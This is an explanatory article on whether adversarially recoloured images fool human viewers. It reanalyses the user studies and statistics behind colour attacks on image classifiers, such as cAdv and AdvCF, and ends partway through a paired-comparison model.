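# Do adversarially coloured images look natural? User studies of how people judge them

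## What colour attacks change and what "looks natural" can mean

An adversarial image is a picture altered so that a computer model misclassifies it while a person still sees the right content. The model is usually an image classifier, a neural network that takes in a picture's pixels and returns a label such as "car" or "pretzel". The classifier under attack is called the victim model, and the attack success rate is the share of attempted images that fool it. Most methods add a faint, noise-like pattern. Colour attacks instead change the colours of part or all of the picture, often by amounts that anyone could see if the two versions were side by side. Their inventors still tend to describe the results as natural-looking, a claim that needs testing on people because it is about how people see the images.

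### Why early attacks capped the change

Interest in the subject grew quickly after Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, made a network misclassify images by adding a "hardly perceptible" perturbation, which they found by searching for the change that most increased the network's error. The result was surprising only because the change was small, since a new label would not have been a failure if the altered picture had looked nothing like the original. Researchers therefore needed a definition of "small" that a computer could check.

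They took it from the mathematics of distance. A digital photo is a long list of numbers, three per pixel (red, green and blue), each between 0 and 255 or, after rescaling, between 0 and 1. For an original x and an altered version x′ with d numbers each, the Lp norm of the difference is

‖x − x′‖p = (|x₁ − x′₁|^p + … + |x_d − x′_d|^p)^(1/p)

With p = 2, the Lp norm is ordinary straight-line distance. As p grows towards infinity, the largest single change dominates, so L∞ is the size of that change. L0 counts how many entries changed. An attack with a cap can alter the picture in any way that keeps the chosen norm below a threshold, usually written ε.

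Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued for capping L∞ on the grounds that digital images often store 8 bits per colour value, which discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the range. A classifier has no good reason to change its answer over differences that small. Their best-known demonstration on photographs used an ε of 0.007. Later work mostly kept the cap but raised it, often far enough to make the noise visible. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018), which Goodfellow co-wrote, explains that the norm-capped problem began as a toy problem, chosen because it was easy to score. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still opens with the small-norm definition.

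The cap is a poor stand-in for human eyesight because a large measured change can leave an image looking much the same, while a small one can make it hard to recognise. In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) point to tiny photos that other researchers had shifted and rotated slightly. The photos still looked much the same, but at least 3,010 of their 3,072 pixel values had changed, and the largest change was at least 0.87 out of a possible 1. Sharif and colleagues also tested the converse on 399 online participants. When they changed about 4% of the pixels in images of handwritten digits, a small L0 distance, people could be brought to name the digit correctly only 3% of the time. A behavioural study, *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019), tested every value of p and several more elaborate similarity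 measures, and found that none of them fitted human perception.

### How a recoloured wall breaks the cap

Suppose a beige wall fills half of a 224 × 224 pixel photo, and an attacker changes its colour from beige (red 200, green 190, blue 170) to a pale blue-grey (170, 190, 200). Red falls by 30 and blue rises by 30 in each of 25,088 pixels. On the 0-to-1 scale, the largest change is 30/255, or about 0.118, which is roughly 17 times the 0.007 in Goodfellow and colleagues' demonstration. The L2 norm of the change is about 26, compared with 2.7 if every colour value in the photo moved by 0.007. The change is very large by either measure, but a person would simply see a room with a blue-grey wall.

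Flipping the direction of the change at random from pixel to pixel, while keeping its size the same, makes some pixels bluer and others yellower. All the norms stay the same because they depend only on the size of each change, but the wall is now covered in coloured speckle. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, built an attack called ReColorAdv on this observation. It applies one function to every pixel, so equal colours stay equal and edges and shading survive. They argue that such uniform changes can be much larger than pixel-by-pixel noise before anyone notices.

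How natural an image looks also depends on what the attacker recolours. The same shift over a face would not change the norms (for an equal area), but it would make the person look ill. Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro (2019) designed *ColorFool* around this difference. After software divides the picture into regions, ColorFool leaves people untouched, keeps sky, vegetation and water within colour ranges that the designers considered natural, and lets everything else, such as walls and curtains, take almost any colour.

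Methods like these are usually called unrestricted attacks, meaning that they don't cap pixel changes. The name is slightly overstated, since many of them impose some other limit, such as ColorFool's ranges or ReColorAdv's bound on how far any one colour may move. Removing the pixel cap also removes whatever assurance it offered that the change is hard to see, but papers usually still claim that it is. *Natural Color Fool* (2022), which presents a later colour attack, describes unrestricted attacks as usually modifying the image significantly while still being able to produce examples that humans cannot perceive.

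The first colour attack shows how loosely researchers have claimed that such images look natural. In *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, Hosseini and Poovendran (2018) shifted the hue and saturation of every pixel by the same random amounts, left brightness alone, and tried new amounts until the classifier failed. The method, called SemAdv (a later face-editing attack called SemanticAdv is unrelated), cut one network's accuracy on small photos from 93.6% to 5.7%. Hosseini and Poovendran called the images "smooth and natural-looking" but ran no user study. A year later, in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019) wrote that people can easily tell such images apart from real ones, but their table of viewer scores leaves the SemAdv row blank. The two groups reached opposite conclusions about the same method, apparently by judging its images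 by eye.

### Lightness and colour as separate numbers

Many colour attacks, and most attempts to measure them, use CIELAB, a colour space the International Commission on Illumination defined in 1976. It describes a colour by its lightness, L, which runs from 0 for black to 100 for white, and its position on two axes. The a axis runs from green (negative) to red (positive), and the b axis from blue (negative) to yellow (positive). Software commonly stores both between −128 and 127. When a and b are both zero, the colour is a grey. Red-green-blue values mix lightness with colour, and equal numerical steps in them can look very unequal. CIELAB separates the two, and distances in it roughly match the differences people see. The match is worse among blues, which is one reason corrected colour-difference formulas came later. The wall above goes from about L 77, a 0, b 11 to about L 76, a −5, b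 −7, so it barely darkens and nearly all the change is from yellow to blue.

This separation helps an attacker because outlines and shading depend largely on lightness. ColorFool changes only a and b. cAdv, the attack by Bhattad and colleagues, keeps the L channel of the original photo and uses a colourising network to add new colours. Both attacks leave shapes unchanged, and people name objects mainly by shape.

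### Four questions behind "natural"

Suppose a phone app applies a warm filter to a photo of a dog on a beach. The filter raises the b values everywhere and the a values a little, so the surf turns cream and the sand orange. Whether the result looks natural depends on which of four questions researchers ask participants.

One meaning of "looks natural" is that the content is still recognisable, as when a recoloured photo of a dog on a beach still plainly shows a dog on a beach. Hosseini and Poovendran's formal definition requires only that people see the same content in the altered picture as in the original. Sharif and colleagues tested recognition by giving altered and unaltered images to separate groups and comparing the labels. They noted that different labels prove the two images look different, while matching labels only make it likely that they look similar. Colour attacks can meet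 this standard very easily, since even a bright green dog is recognisable as a dog.

A much harder requirement is that viewers cannot tell the altered image from its original. The beach photo and the repainted wall both fail at a glance. Gilmer and colleagues reserve the word "indistinguishable" for this case because it makes the comparison with a starting point explicit. Other writers use it more loosely, for altered images that viewers cannot tell from real photographs in general, so it helps to check which sense a paper uses.

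A study can also show the picture without the original and ask whether it looks modified. Gilmer and colleagues call an image that passes "non-suspicious", meaning that it would strike a person as a real input. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025), a framework for running such studies, includes a version of this in its definition of an unrestricted adversarial example. The repainted wall probably passes, but the beach photo does not, because anyone who has used a photo app will recognise the orange cast. The study's wording matters a lot. In an earlier prototype of the framework, described in *How Real Is Real?*, Fazlija, Orlov and colleagues (2024) explained common modifications, including image filters, to participants, so a participant who followed the explanation should mark the beach photo as modified. The same person would probably say yes if asked whether it is a real photograph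 of a real dog.

The last sense is acceptability, meaning whether a viewer would find the image fit for a stated use even if they can see that somebody has edited it. In *Adversarial Image Color Transformations in Explicit Color Filter Space*, Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020) asked viewers about this for several colour attacks. The beach photo does well because people often post filtered holiday pictures. But acceptability depends on the use as much as on the image, and the same filter would be useless in a paint catalogue.

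The warm filter therefore gives a recognisable, acceptable and visibly modified picture, which a paper could truthfully report as a success or a failure. The strictest test is whether viewers can tell an image from its original. If they cannot, the image will do about as well as the original on recognition, suspicion and acceptability. But doing well on those measures does not show that viewers cannot tell the two apart, and a high recognition score in particular is almost no evidence of whether anyone noticed the colours.

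### Three ways to ask, and what guessing looks like

In a paired test, the viewer sees two images and must choose one. Bhattad and colleagues, for example, showed workers an adversarial image and its original together for three seconds and asked them to pick the realistic one. Someone who guesses picks each image half the time, so 0.5 is chance, and a lower share for the adversarial image means that viewers tend to recognise the original. The share can be 0.5 even when viewers see a difference, because the question is which image is realistic. Everyone would see that the beige wall and the blue-grey one differ, yet have no grounds for calling either fake. An average of 0.5 can also hide a split, with viewers almost always choosing some altered images and almost never choosing others. If both images in a pair come from attacks, an even result means only that viewers find them equally realistic,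 and both may look very unnatural.

In a single-image yes/no test, viewers see one picture at a time and judge whether it has been modified. This format has no fixed chance level, so the rate at which viewers call altered images modified has to be compared with the rate for untouched photos, and a study needs to include both. Suppose viewers call 30% of the altered images modified. If they also call 30% of untouched photos modified, they cannot tell the two apart, but if they call only 5% of untouched photos modified, they are catching a good many of the altered ones. Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for the gap between the two rates because it depends on the mix of images. When nine pictures in ten are altered, a viewer who always answers "modified" scores 90%.

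A rating scale records how certain people are, rather than just a yes or no. The 2024 prototype used a slider from −100 (certain that the image is unmodified) to +100 (certain that it is modified). The argument for a scale is that a forced choice can give the same score to an attack whose changes are imperceptible and to one whose changes barely convince the average viewer. The average rating of attacked images is compared with that of real images from the same source, not with the midpoint of the scale, because people may be suspicious of real photos, especially old or badly lit ones. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues treat an attack as imperceptible when the two averages lie within a fixed tolerance of each other. Showing this requires an equivalence test, because failing to find a difference does not establish that the averages are that close.

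Careless viewers bias the results in the attack's favour in all three formats. Random clicking gives 0.5 in a paired test, equal rates in a yes/no test and equal averages on a scale, which are the results an attack's inventor hopes for. Attention checks are therefore important in these studies.

### Whether viewers should see the original

Viewers look for differences when the original image is on the screen, but otherwise they can only compare the picture with their general sense of how such things look. That makes them strict about the colours of skin and sky and lenient about those of walls.

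The argument for leaving the original out rests on who would see an adversarial image in practice. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need a change that nobody could distinguish from the original, and did not find a compelling one. Pirates who stream a boxing match past a copyright filter can crop the video or film it off a television, because the audience wants to see the fight and will tolerate the changes. Someone who disguises their face to get past a camera and a guard needs to look like a real person, but the guard has never seen the undisguised face. A subtler change may give an attacker deniability or more time before discovery, but these attacks don't require it. Zhao and colleagues argued that people come across adversarial images "in isolation", with no original to compare them with, so an attack can be distinguishable and still arouse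 no suspicion.

This seems right for strangers scrolling past a picture, so a single-image test better matches most of the threats that researchers describe. But some viewers have something to compare the picture with. A guard at a checkpoint may have the matching database photo on a screen. Zhao and colleagues suggest that people could use adversarial images to protect their own privacy, and someone who recolours their own holiday photo before posting it knows what the original looked like. Gilmer and colleagues add that even with the original at hand, noticing a change depends on how long people look and whether they have a reason to search for one. A crowd worker who glances at a picture for three seconds and an owner who looks at it slowly could well judge it differently.

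## cAdv: picking the realistic image from a pair

Bhattad and colleagues presented cAdv, their attack that recolours photos with a neural network, at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2020. In their study, 598 crowd workers chose the more realistic of two images. They concluded that the workers had "a hard time distinguishing" the recoloured photos, which is roughly right for the mildest versions of the attack but overstates how realistic the strongest versions looked.

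### How cAdv chooses its colours

The colouring network comes from ordinary graphics research. In *Real-Time User-Guided Image Colorization with Learned Deep Priors*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2017) trained it on 1.3 million photos to colour black-and-white pictures with a little help from a person. It takes in the L channel, hints (a and b values at a few points) and a mask marking where the hints are, and returns a and b values for every pixel. If someone puts a red dot on a grey T-shirt, the whole shirt usually turns red, because the network has learned to spread a hint across an object and stop at the edge.

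cAdv attacks through the dots. It starts with hints taken from the photo's own colours, lets the network colour the picture, and shows the result to the victim model. It then works out which small changes to the hints and the mask would push the model towards a wrong label, makes them, and repeats until the model gives that label. The colourisation network itself stays fixed. Bhattad and colleagues also tried altering the network's weights, which made the search easier but gave unrealistic colours.

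Leaving the network unchanged keeps the new colours smooth and mostly inside the outlines of objects, but it doesn't guarantee that they are plausible. When Zhang and colleagues placed three green points on an actor's face, the network turned the whole face green. An attack that can move the hints freely could do the same, so cAdv needs a way to steer large changes towards things that could be any colour.

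It gets one from a second output of the network, which gives each pixel a probability for each of 313 possible colours. The spread of those probabilities can be summed up as an entropy:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p₃₁₃ ln p₃₁₃)

H is 0 if all the probability falls on one colour, about 1.39 if it falls evenly on four colours, and about 5.75 if it falls evenly on all 313. Grass should therefore have low entropy and an umbrella high entropy. cAdv sorts the photo's pixels into 8 clusters of similar colour, averages the entropy within each cluster, and takes its starting hints from the k clusters with the lowest averages.

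In a photo of a red umbrella on a grey street, the street might be the only part that gets hints in its true colour at k = 1, and the attack can repaint the umbrella, the shopfronts and the coats. At k = 8 every cluster supplies hints, including the umbrella, so the attack starts close to the original colours, though it then adjusts them.

Entropy is an imperfect guide to what people will accept because it measures the network's uncertainty, not the viewer's. Zhang and colleagues mention that their network predicts a wide range of colours for a parrot because parrots come in many colours. A viewer who knows the species would still notice immediately if a blue-and-yellow macaw were pink.

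A larger k makes the images more realistic but the attack weaker. Bhattad and colleagues report that as they took hints from more clusters, the images fooled other classifiers less often and survived fewer defences, such as JPEG compression. This is probably because true-colour hints leave fewer colours to search. The researchers chose 50 hints from 4 clusters as the best compromise.

### A test borrowed from colourisation research

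The user study follows a format that Zhang, Isola and Efros (2016) devised in *Colorful Image Colorization* to test an earlier automatic colouriser. They showed people a colour photo and a recoloured version of it, each for one second, and asked them to click on the one with fake colours. Forty people judged each method. Each person did ten practice trials with feedback, then 40 without. The best method fooled people on 32% of trials. A method that reproduced the original colours exactly would be expected to score 50%.

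A score of 32% was good for a colouriser, which had to guess every colour from a grey picture. An attacker starts with the original photo and would score 50% by leaving it unchanged, so a score slightly below 50% is much less impressive for an attack than for a colouriser.

Xiao, Zhu and colleagues brought the format to adversarial images in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (2018). Their attack, stAdv, moves pixels instead of changing their colours. Each pixel of the altered image takes its value from a slightly displaced point in the original, and a penalty on differences in movement between neighbouring pixels makes the picture bend smoothly. The researchers showed each of 600 altered images beside its original for two seconds, then gave participants unlimited time to choose the more realistic one. Across 2,740 judgements from 93 people, participants chose the altered image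 47.01% of the time, with a stated margin of 1.96 points.

Xiao and colleagues concluded that the images were "almost indistinguishable" from natural ones. They do not explain the margin, but it is probably a 95% margin, which would be about 1.9 points for 2,740 independent judgements. The range would then be about 45% to 49%, which excludes 50%, so people could pick the original slightly more often than chance. The advantage was small enough that "almost indistinguishable" is a fair description.

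### What the workers chose

Bhattad and colleagues used 200 adversarial images for each attack and showed each pair for three seconds. They report 600 distinct pairs per attack, with at least 10 workers judging each pair. No worker could do more than five rounds, and they excluded anyone who finished in under 30 seconds. The preference score is the number of times workers chose an image divided by the number of times it appeared.

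Two attacks that add faint noise scored 0.506 and 0.497, as they should if nobody can see the noise. (The main results and the appendix assign these two scores to opposite attacks, which makes no difference here.) The scores for cAdv were lower:

| k (clusters supplying hints) | Preference score | Standard errors below 0.5, if 2,000 judgements | Standard errors below 0.5, if 6,000 judgements | Share noticing, if viewers notice or guess |
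|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.427 | 6.5 | 11.3 | 14.6% |
| 2 | 0.437 | 5.6 | 9.8 | 12.6% |
| 4 | 0.473 | 2.4 | 4.2 | 5.4% |
| 8 | 0.476 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 4.8% |

The four cAdv scores average 0.453, but Bhattad and colleagues give the average as 0.476, which is the score for k = 8 alone. The average they give for their texture attack is also the score of its best single setting. The slip matters because k = 8 has the least freedom to recolour, while the versions that hold up best against defences scored 0.427 and 0.437. Their preferred setting, k = 4, scored nearly as high as k = 8, so 0.476 is only slightly too high for the attack they recommend.

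The scores do support one of the paper's main arguments. cAdv changes pixel values far more than the noise attacks do, yet viewers chose its images nearly as often, at least for k = 4 and k = 8. Nobody could have predicted this from an Lp norm of the pixel changes.

### How far the scores are from chance

A score based on n independent judgements has a standard error of about √(0.25/n) when the true value is near one half. The number of judgements is slightly unclear. If 10 workers judged each of 200 pairs, n is 2,000 and the standard error is about 0.011. If there were 600 pairs, as in the study's description, n is 6,000 and the standard error is about 0.0065. Either way, 0.427 is much too far below 0.5 to be due to chance.

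The judgements weren't fully independent, though, because several workers saw the same pair, and most of them would have given the same answer to a pair with a garish purple lawn. In the most extreme case, all 10 workers on a pair would always agree, and 2,000 judgements would carry only as much information as 200. The standard error would then be about 0.035, and 0.427 would still be 2.1 standard errors below chance, so the result for k = 1 is fairly safe.

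It is uncertain whether the result for k = 8 differs from chance. With 2,000 judgements, a correlation of 0.03 between the answers to the same pair would bring 0.476 inside the usual 95% range around chance. With 6,000, the correlation would have to be about 0.3. Repeated answers from the same worker could widen the range further. Comparing cAdv with the noise attacks instead of with exactly 0.5 is also reasonable, because they went through the same test. The gap between k = 8 and those attacks is 0.021 or 0.030, depending on the attack. That is between 1.3 and 1.9 standard errors with 2,000 judgements per attack, and between 2.3 and 3.3 with 6,000. I think workers probably did slightly better than chance at k = 8.

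### From a score to a rate of noticing

A simple model turns a preference score into something more intuitive. Suppose that in a share q of trials the viewer notices something wrong with the altered image and picks the other one, and that in the rest the viewer guesses. The preference score is then

p = (1 − q)/2, which gives q = 1 − 2p

At k = 1, q is about 15%, and at k = 8 it is about 5%. Calculating q doubles the score and therefore its uncertainty, so with 2,000 independent judgements the 95% ranges are roughly 10% to 19% and 0.4% to 9%. The same calculation gives about 6% for stAdv and 36% for the 2016 colouriser.

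The model holds only if everyone who notices a change also prefers the original, which is often false for colour. In the 2016 study, Zhang and colleagues found that people judged some recoloured photos more real than the originals, often because the originals had poor white balance or odd colours. If some viewers prefer the altered image, 1 − 2p is only the share who prefer the original minus the share who prefer the altered one. A score of 0.476 could come from 5% of viewers noticing and 95% guessing, or from 25% choosing the original for a reason, 20% choosing the recoloured version for a reason, and 55% guessing. The 5% is therefore best treated as a minimum for the share of viewers who notice the change.

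Inattention has an effect in the same direction. In a tenth of the 2016 trials, one image had colours copied from another photo chosen at random, and participants identified it as the fake 87% of the time. Under the same model, they noticed the fake in 74% of those trials and guessed in the rest, even though the colours had nothing to do with the scene. If cAdv's workers were equally distractible, an attentive viewer would notice about 20% of the k = 1 images and 6% or 7% of the k = 8 ones. This adjustment is rough, because cAdv's workers were different people and had three seconds instead of one.

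The model also does not separate the effect of the viewer from the effect of the image. A rate of 15% could mean that every viewer has a modest chance of spotting each image, or that about one image in seven is so badly coloured that every viewer spots it. An attacker who can check the images by eye would much prefer the second case, because they could discard the bad ones.

### Which photos appeared together

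All of this assumes that each recoloured photo appeared beside its own original, which is the most natural reading of the study's description, but two of the reported numbers suggest otherwise. Pairing 200 altered images with their own originals would give only 200 distinct pairs, yet Bhattad and colleagues count 600 for each attack.

The other clue is in the appendix, which breaks the preference scores down by the type of object in the photo. Even for tiny noise, the scores range from 0.27 for one type to 0.75 for another. If workers had seen the same photo twice, once with invisible noise, they would have had no basis for choosing, and every type should have scored about 0.5. Chance can't plausibly explain the spread, because even with only 100 judgements per type, 0.27 and 0.75 would each be more than four standard errors from 0.5. Most likely, many pairs showed different photos, and workers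 picked whichever subject or scene looked more real to them.

If so, the study appears to test a direct comparison of colours but actually tests whether each picture looks plausible. A worker who sees a recoloured umbrella next to an unrelated photo of a pretzel cannot compare their colours directly. This is closer to a single-image test, but it is less sensitive to the colours because workers may also prefer one subject over the other. If the pairing is random, these preferences cancel out in the average, but they add judgements unrelated to the attack, which act like guesses and pull the score towards 0.5. Viewers who saw each image with its own original might have preferred the original considerably more often.

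### How cAdv compares with honest colouring

Mixed pairs would also help to explain why cAdv did so much better than the network it is built on. When Zhang and colleagues tested that network in 2017, its automatic colourings fooled viewers only 18.6% of the time. Colourings guided by novices, who had a minute to place hints on each image, reached 30.0%. The best of three sets of colourings from a stronger colouriser, described in *Colorization Transformer* (2021), reached 42.3%. cAdv's lowest score is 42.7%, even though viewers had longer to look and its colourings also had to fool a classifier.

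The gap is surely due partly to cAdv starting with hints in the true colours. At k = 8 it draws hints from the whole original image, which the novices in the 2017 study never saw. The colourisation tests also asked people to find the fake, and the 2016 version first trained them with feedback, which may have made them more alert than workers who simply chose the realistic picture. Zhang and colleagues warn that scores can shift between runs of the same test because the pool of crowd workers changes. The gap is therefore not good evidence that adversarial colours look better than non-adversarial ones, and comparisons within one study, such as cAdv against faint noise, are more trustworthy than comparisons between studies.

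### Whether workers had a hard time

Taken at face value, the scores mean that workers picked the unaltered image 57.3% of the time at k = 1 and 52.4% at k = 8. Guessing would give 50%, so "having a hard time" is a fair description for k = 4 and k = 8. The choice was also difficult at k = 1 and k = 2, but workers could identify some of the altered images by their colours.

An equivalence test is a stricter way to check the claim. If a score within 0.05 of chance counts as close enough, k = 8 passes, because its 90% range with 2,000 independent judgements is about 0.458 to 0.494. The setting k = 4 only just passes, while k = 1 and k = 2 fail because their scores are already outside the margin. But Bhattad and colleagues did not set a margin in advance, and all four settings would fail with a margin of 0.02.

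Even passing this test would not show that the changes were invisible, because Bhattad and colleagues asked only which picture looked realistic. When Fazlija and colleagues later asked viewers to rate single images as real or modified, cAdv's images did not pass as unmodified. They also note that earlier human studies of such attacks, including Bhattad and colleagues', typically lack one or more of the usual safeguards, such as attention checks, participant screening and calculating in advance how many judgements are needed. Colour-blindness is an obvious thing to screen for, since a worker who cannot tell two reds apart can only guess.

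## AdvCF: choosing which image is more acceptable to share

Zhao and colleagues asked workers which of two altered versions of a photo would be more acceptable to share on social media, whereas Bhattad and colleagues asked which of two pictures looked realistic. Zhao and colleagues compared four colour attacks, including their own, AdvCF (Adversarial Color Filter). cAdv's images ranked first and AdvCF's third. This ranking is fairly reliable, but it cannot show whether people would find any of the images acceptable.

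### Four ways to recolour a photo

ColorFool, the attack by Shamsabadi and colleagues, adds random amounts to the a and b values of each region. If the victim model still gives the right label, it draws new amounts. It leaves people unchanged, but its limits on the other protected regions are fairly loose. Vegetation has to stay between green and yellow, and sky and water between green and blue, so even a vivid green sky is allowed. Early attempts use only a small fraction of each random amount and later attempts use more, so a photo that fools the model after a few attempts changes less than one that needs many.

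ReColorAdv defines its single colour function on a grid of sample colours and interpolates between them. It caps colour changes and also has a penalty that makes neighbouring colours on the grid change by similar amounts, which preserves smooth gradients such as those in a sunset. cAdv instead recolours a photo through a colourisation network, so it can treat two objects of the same colour differently.

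AdvCF imitates the colour curves in photo software such as Photoshop. A curve takes the old value of a channel (red, green or blue, from 0 to 1) and returns a new one. AdvCF splits each curve into K straight pieces of equal width and gives piece i a weight θᵢ, which sets how steep it is. For a value x that falls in piece k, the new value is

F(x) = (θ₁ + … + θₖ₋₁ + (Kx − k + 1) θₖ) / (θ₁ + … + θ_K)

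If all the weights are equal, the photo does not change. Suppose K is 4 and the weights for red are 1, 3, 1 and 1. A red value of 0.40 falls in the second piece and becomes (1 + 0.6 × 3)/6, or about 0.47. A red value of 0.20 falls in the first piece and becomes 0.8/6, or about 0.13. If the green and blue curves stay straight, mid-greys turn slightly pink and dark greys turn slightly blue-green. In the study, AdvCF used 64 pieces per channel, and one piece could be up to 16 times as steep as another. The attack adjusts the weights step by step to push the victim model towards a wrong label.

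The curves never slope downwards, so within each channel a brighter pixel never becomes darker than a dimmer one. AdvCF applies the same curves to the whole photo, so areas of one colour stay uniform, but it can't recolour a wall without also recolouring a face of a similar shade.

### Earlier evidence without viewers

To support their claim that ColorFool's images look natural, Shamsabadi and colleagues scored them with NIMA (neural image assessment), a network that predicts how highly people would rate a photo. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos, ColorFool's images averaged 5.23 or 5.24, depending on which model was attacked, and the untouched photos averaged 5.23. On a set of scene photos, ColorFool's images averaged between 5.19 and 5.22, compared with 5.02 for the untouched photos.

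These scores are weak evidence of whether the colours were natural. Shamsabadi and colleagues also tried a version of ColorFool without the natural colour ranges. They described its colours as unrealistic, yet it scored 5.23 to 5.25 on ImageNet. SemAdv, which they criticised for the same fault, scored only about 4.8 on ImageNet but scored slightly higher than the untouched scene photos. Zhao and colleagues later deliberately tried to lower NIMA's scores. Noise attacks pushed all 1,000 high-quality photos into the low-quality class, while recolouring in the style of two Instagram filters moved only 26% and 39% of them. NIMA's score apparently depends only weakly on smooth colour changes, so it is a poor measure for evaluating colour attacks.

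AdvCF's predecessor, ACE, was published with even less evidence of image quality. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020) introduced the attack in *Adversarial Color Enhancement*, using the same kind of colour curve but penalising large adjustments instead of capping them. As evidence, they offered a range of example images, and they concluded that ACE produced better-looking images than ReColorAdv and cAdv, whose "abnormal color stains" they pointed out. They added the user study when they expanded this work into the AdvCF article.

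### Making the attacks equally strong

An attack could look best in any comparison by barely changing the photos. cAdv has a mild setting and several stronger ones, and ReColorAdv's cap can be tight or loose, so a comparison at arbitrary settings would mostly show which attack had the gentlest setting. Ideally, researchers would hold either looks or strength equal and compare the other. Zhao and colleagues saw no practical way to hold looks equal, because the attacks limit their changes in such different ways, so they held strength equal and had viewers judge the looks.

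They measured strength by success against unseen models, meaning classifiers that the attacker did not use when making the images. Zhao and colleagues considered success against the victim model an unfair measure because ColorFool searches at random, while the other three attacks use the model's gradients, which show how each adjustment would affect the model's answer. Unseen models are also closer to real conditions, since an attacker often has no access to the classifier. They took AdvCF's success as the target and loosened the limits on ReColorAdv and cAdv until they roughly matched it:

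| Attack | Setting | Success against the victim model | Average success against four unseen models |
|---|---|---|---|
| cAdv | hints from 2 clusters (k = 2) | 93.0% | 38.6% |
| ReColorAdv | cap of 0.18 | 90.0% | 40.2% |
| AdvCF | 64 pieces, steepness ratio up to 16 | 88.7% | 39.5% |
| ColorFool | up to 500 attempts | 60.2% | 41.9% |

The averages are close, but the gaps on some individual models are larger. For example, ColorFool fooled one of the unseen models on 41.6% of photos, while cAdv fooled it on 31.2%. ColorFool was slightly the strongest attack on average, which could explain part of any disadvantage in how its images look, but the difference in strength is too small to explain a large one.

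The tuning also meant that viewers saw stronger recolouring than some of the methods' inventors had recommended. Bhattad and colleagues preferred k = 4 for cAdv, and k = 2 was one of the two settings at which their workers noticeably favoured real photos. The ACE paper lists ReColorAdv's original cap as about 0.06, and the cap used here was nearly three times that.

### What the workers did

Zhao and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each item was a pyramid of three images, with the original photo at the top and two altered versions, made by different attacks, side by side below it. The workers imagined sharing an image on a platform such as Facebook and chose the altered version they found more visually acceptable. The researchers had them compare two versions because they thought people would find it hard to decide outright whether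 an image is acceptable. Workers earned $0.40 for every ten pyramids.

The study used 222 photos. The four attacks can be paired in six ways, so there were 1,332 pyramids. Each was judged 10 times, giving 13,320 choices, or about 50 for each worker whose answers counted.

Some extra items were checks, in which the two lower pictures were identical. Workers could presumably mark such a pair as the same, because Zhao and colleagues graded them on precision (how often such a mark was right) and recall (how many of the identical pairs they caught). The grade was an F-score that combines precision P and recall R:

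F = 1.25PR / (0.25P + R)

This version gives more weight to precision, so calling two different pictures identical lowered a worker's grade more than missing an identical pair. For each photo, the researchers kept the judgements of the 10 workers with the highest grades. That left 262 of the 346 workers, with an average precision of 0.98, recall of 0.93 and F-score of 0.97.

These checks are a much better safeguard against random clicking than the 30-second minimum in cAdv's study. But a worker can pass by comparing the two lower pictures carefully, without considering whether to share them. Choosing the best performers may also favour unusually observant people, who could be stricter about colour than most social media users.

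### Which images they preferred

Each row shows how often workers chose that attack's image over the image from the attack named in the column:

| | over cAdv | over ReColorAdv | over AdvCF | over ColorFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cAdv | – | 55.7% | 68.0% | 74.0% |
| ReColorAdv | 44.3% | – | 67.1% | 69.7% |
| AdvCF | 32.0% | 32.9% | – | 60.1% |
| ColorFool | 26.0% | 30.3% | 39.9% | – |

With 2,220 choices per pairing, the standard error is about 1.1 percentage points if the choices are independent. In the extreme case where all 10 workers on a pyramid always agreed, it would be about 3.4 points. Even then, AdvCF would lead ColorFool by three standard errors, and cAdv and ReColorAdv would lead both by more. cAdv would lead ReColorAdv by only 1.7 standard errors, so the order of the top two is less certain than the rest.

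The results were unfavourable to the researchers' own method, AdvCF, which makes them more believable. They are also hard to reconcile with the earlier judgement that ACE looked better than cAdv and ReColorAdv. The settings differed, and AdvCF at full strength probably changes photos more than ACE did. But cAdv was at its mildest setting in the ACE comparison and at a much stronger one here, and viewers still preferred it to AdvCF about two times in three.

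Zhao and colleagues attribute ReColorAdv's good result to its tighter limits on changes in colour than on changes in brightness, because people are more sensitive to changes in colour. The altered images often look like faded photographs. Another of their experiments supports this explanation. When they converted the altered images to grey, ReColorAdv's images still fooled classifiers more often than those of the other colour attacks, as expected if much of the change is in brightness.

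ColorFool's images had two visible faults. Objects outside the four protected categories often came out in unrealistic colours, and the software that divides photos into regions made mistakes, which left recoloured patches with the wrong outlines. The first fault matters a lot for ImageNet photos, because many show animals and ColorFool can give an animal such as a dog any colour. Of ImageNet's 1,000 labels, 398 are animals, including 130 breeds of dog, according to *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters* (Shamsabadi, Oh and Cavallaro, 2020).

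The percentages also average over photos on which workers disagreed with the overall ranking. Zhao and colleagues show several photos for which at least 8 of 10 workers chose AdvCF's version over a rival's. If AdvCF had the same 32% chance against cAdv on every photo, we would expect such a result on only about 0.6 of the 222 photos, so the content of the photo probably affects which version workers choose. When the researchers inspected the images, they found that AdvCF did better than cAdv when its overall tint happened to suit the scene, and worse when the tint gave something recognisable the wrong colour.

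### One scale for four attacks

Six percentages are awkward to read as a ranking, and they could have contradicted each other, with cAdv beating ReColorAdv, ReColorAdv beating AdvCF and AdvCF beating cAdv. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for paired choices, tests whether a single score per attack can account for all of them. If attacks i and j have scores sᵢ and sⱼ, the model predicts that people choose i with probability

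P = 1 / (1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ))

which is the same as

ln(P / (1 − P)) = sᵢ − sⱼ

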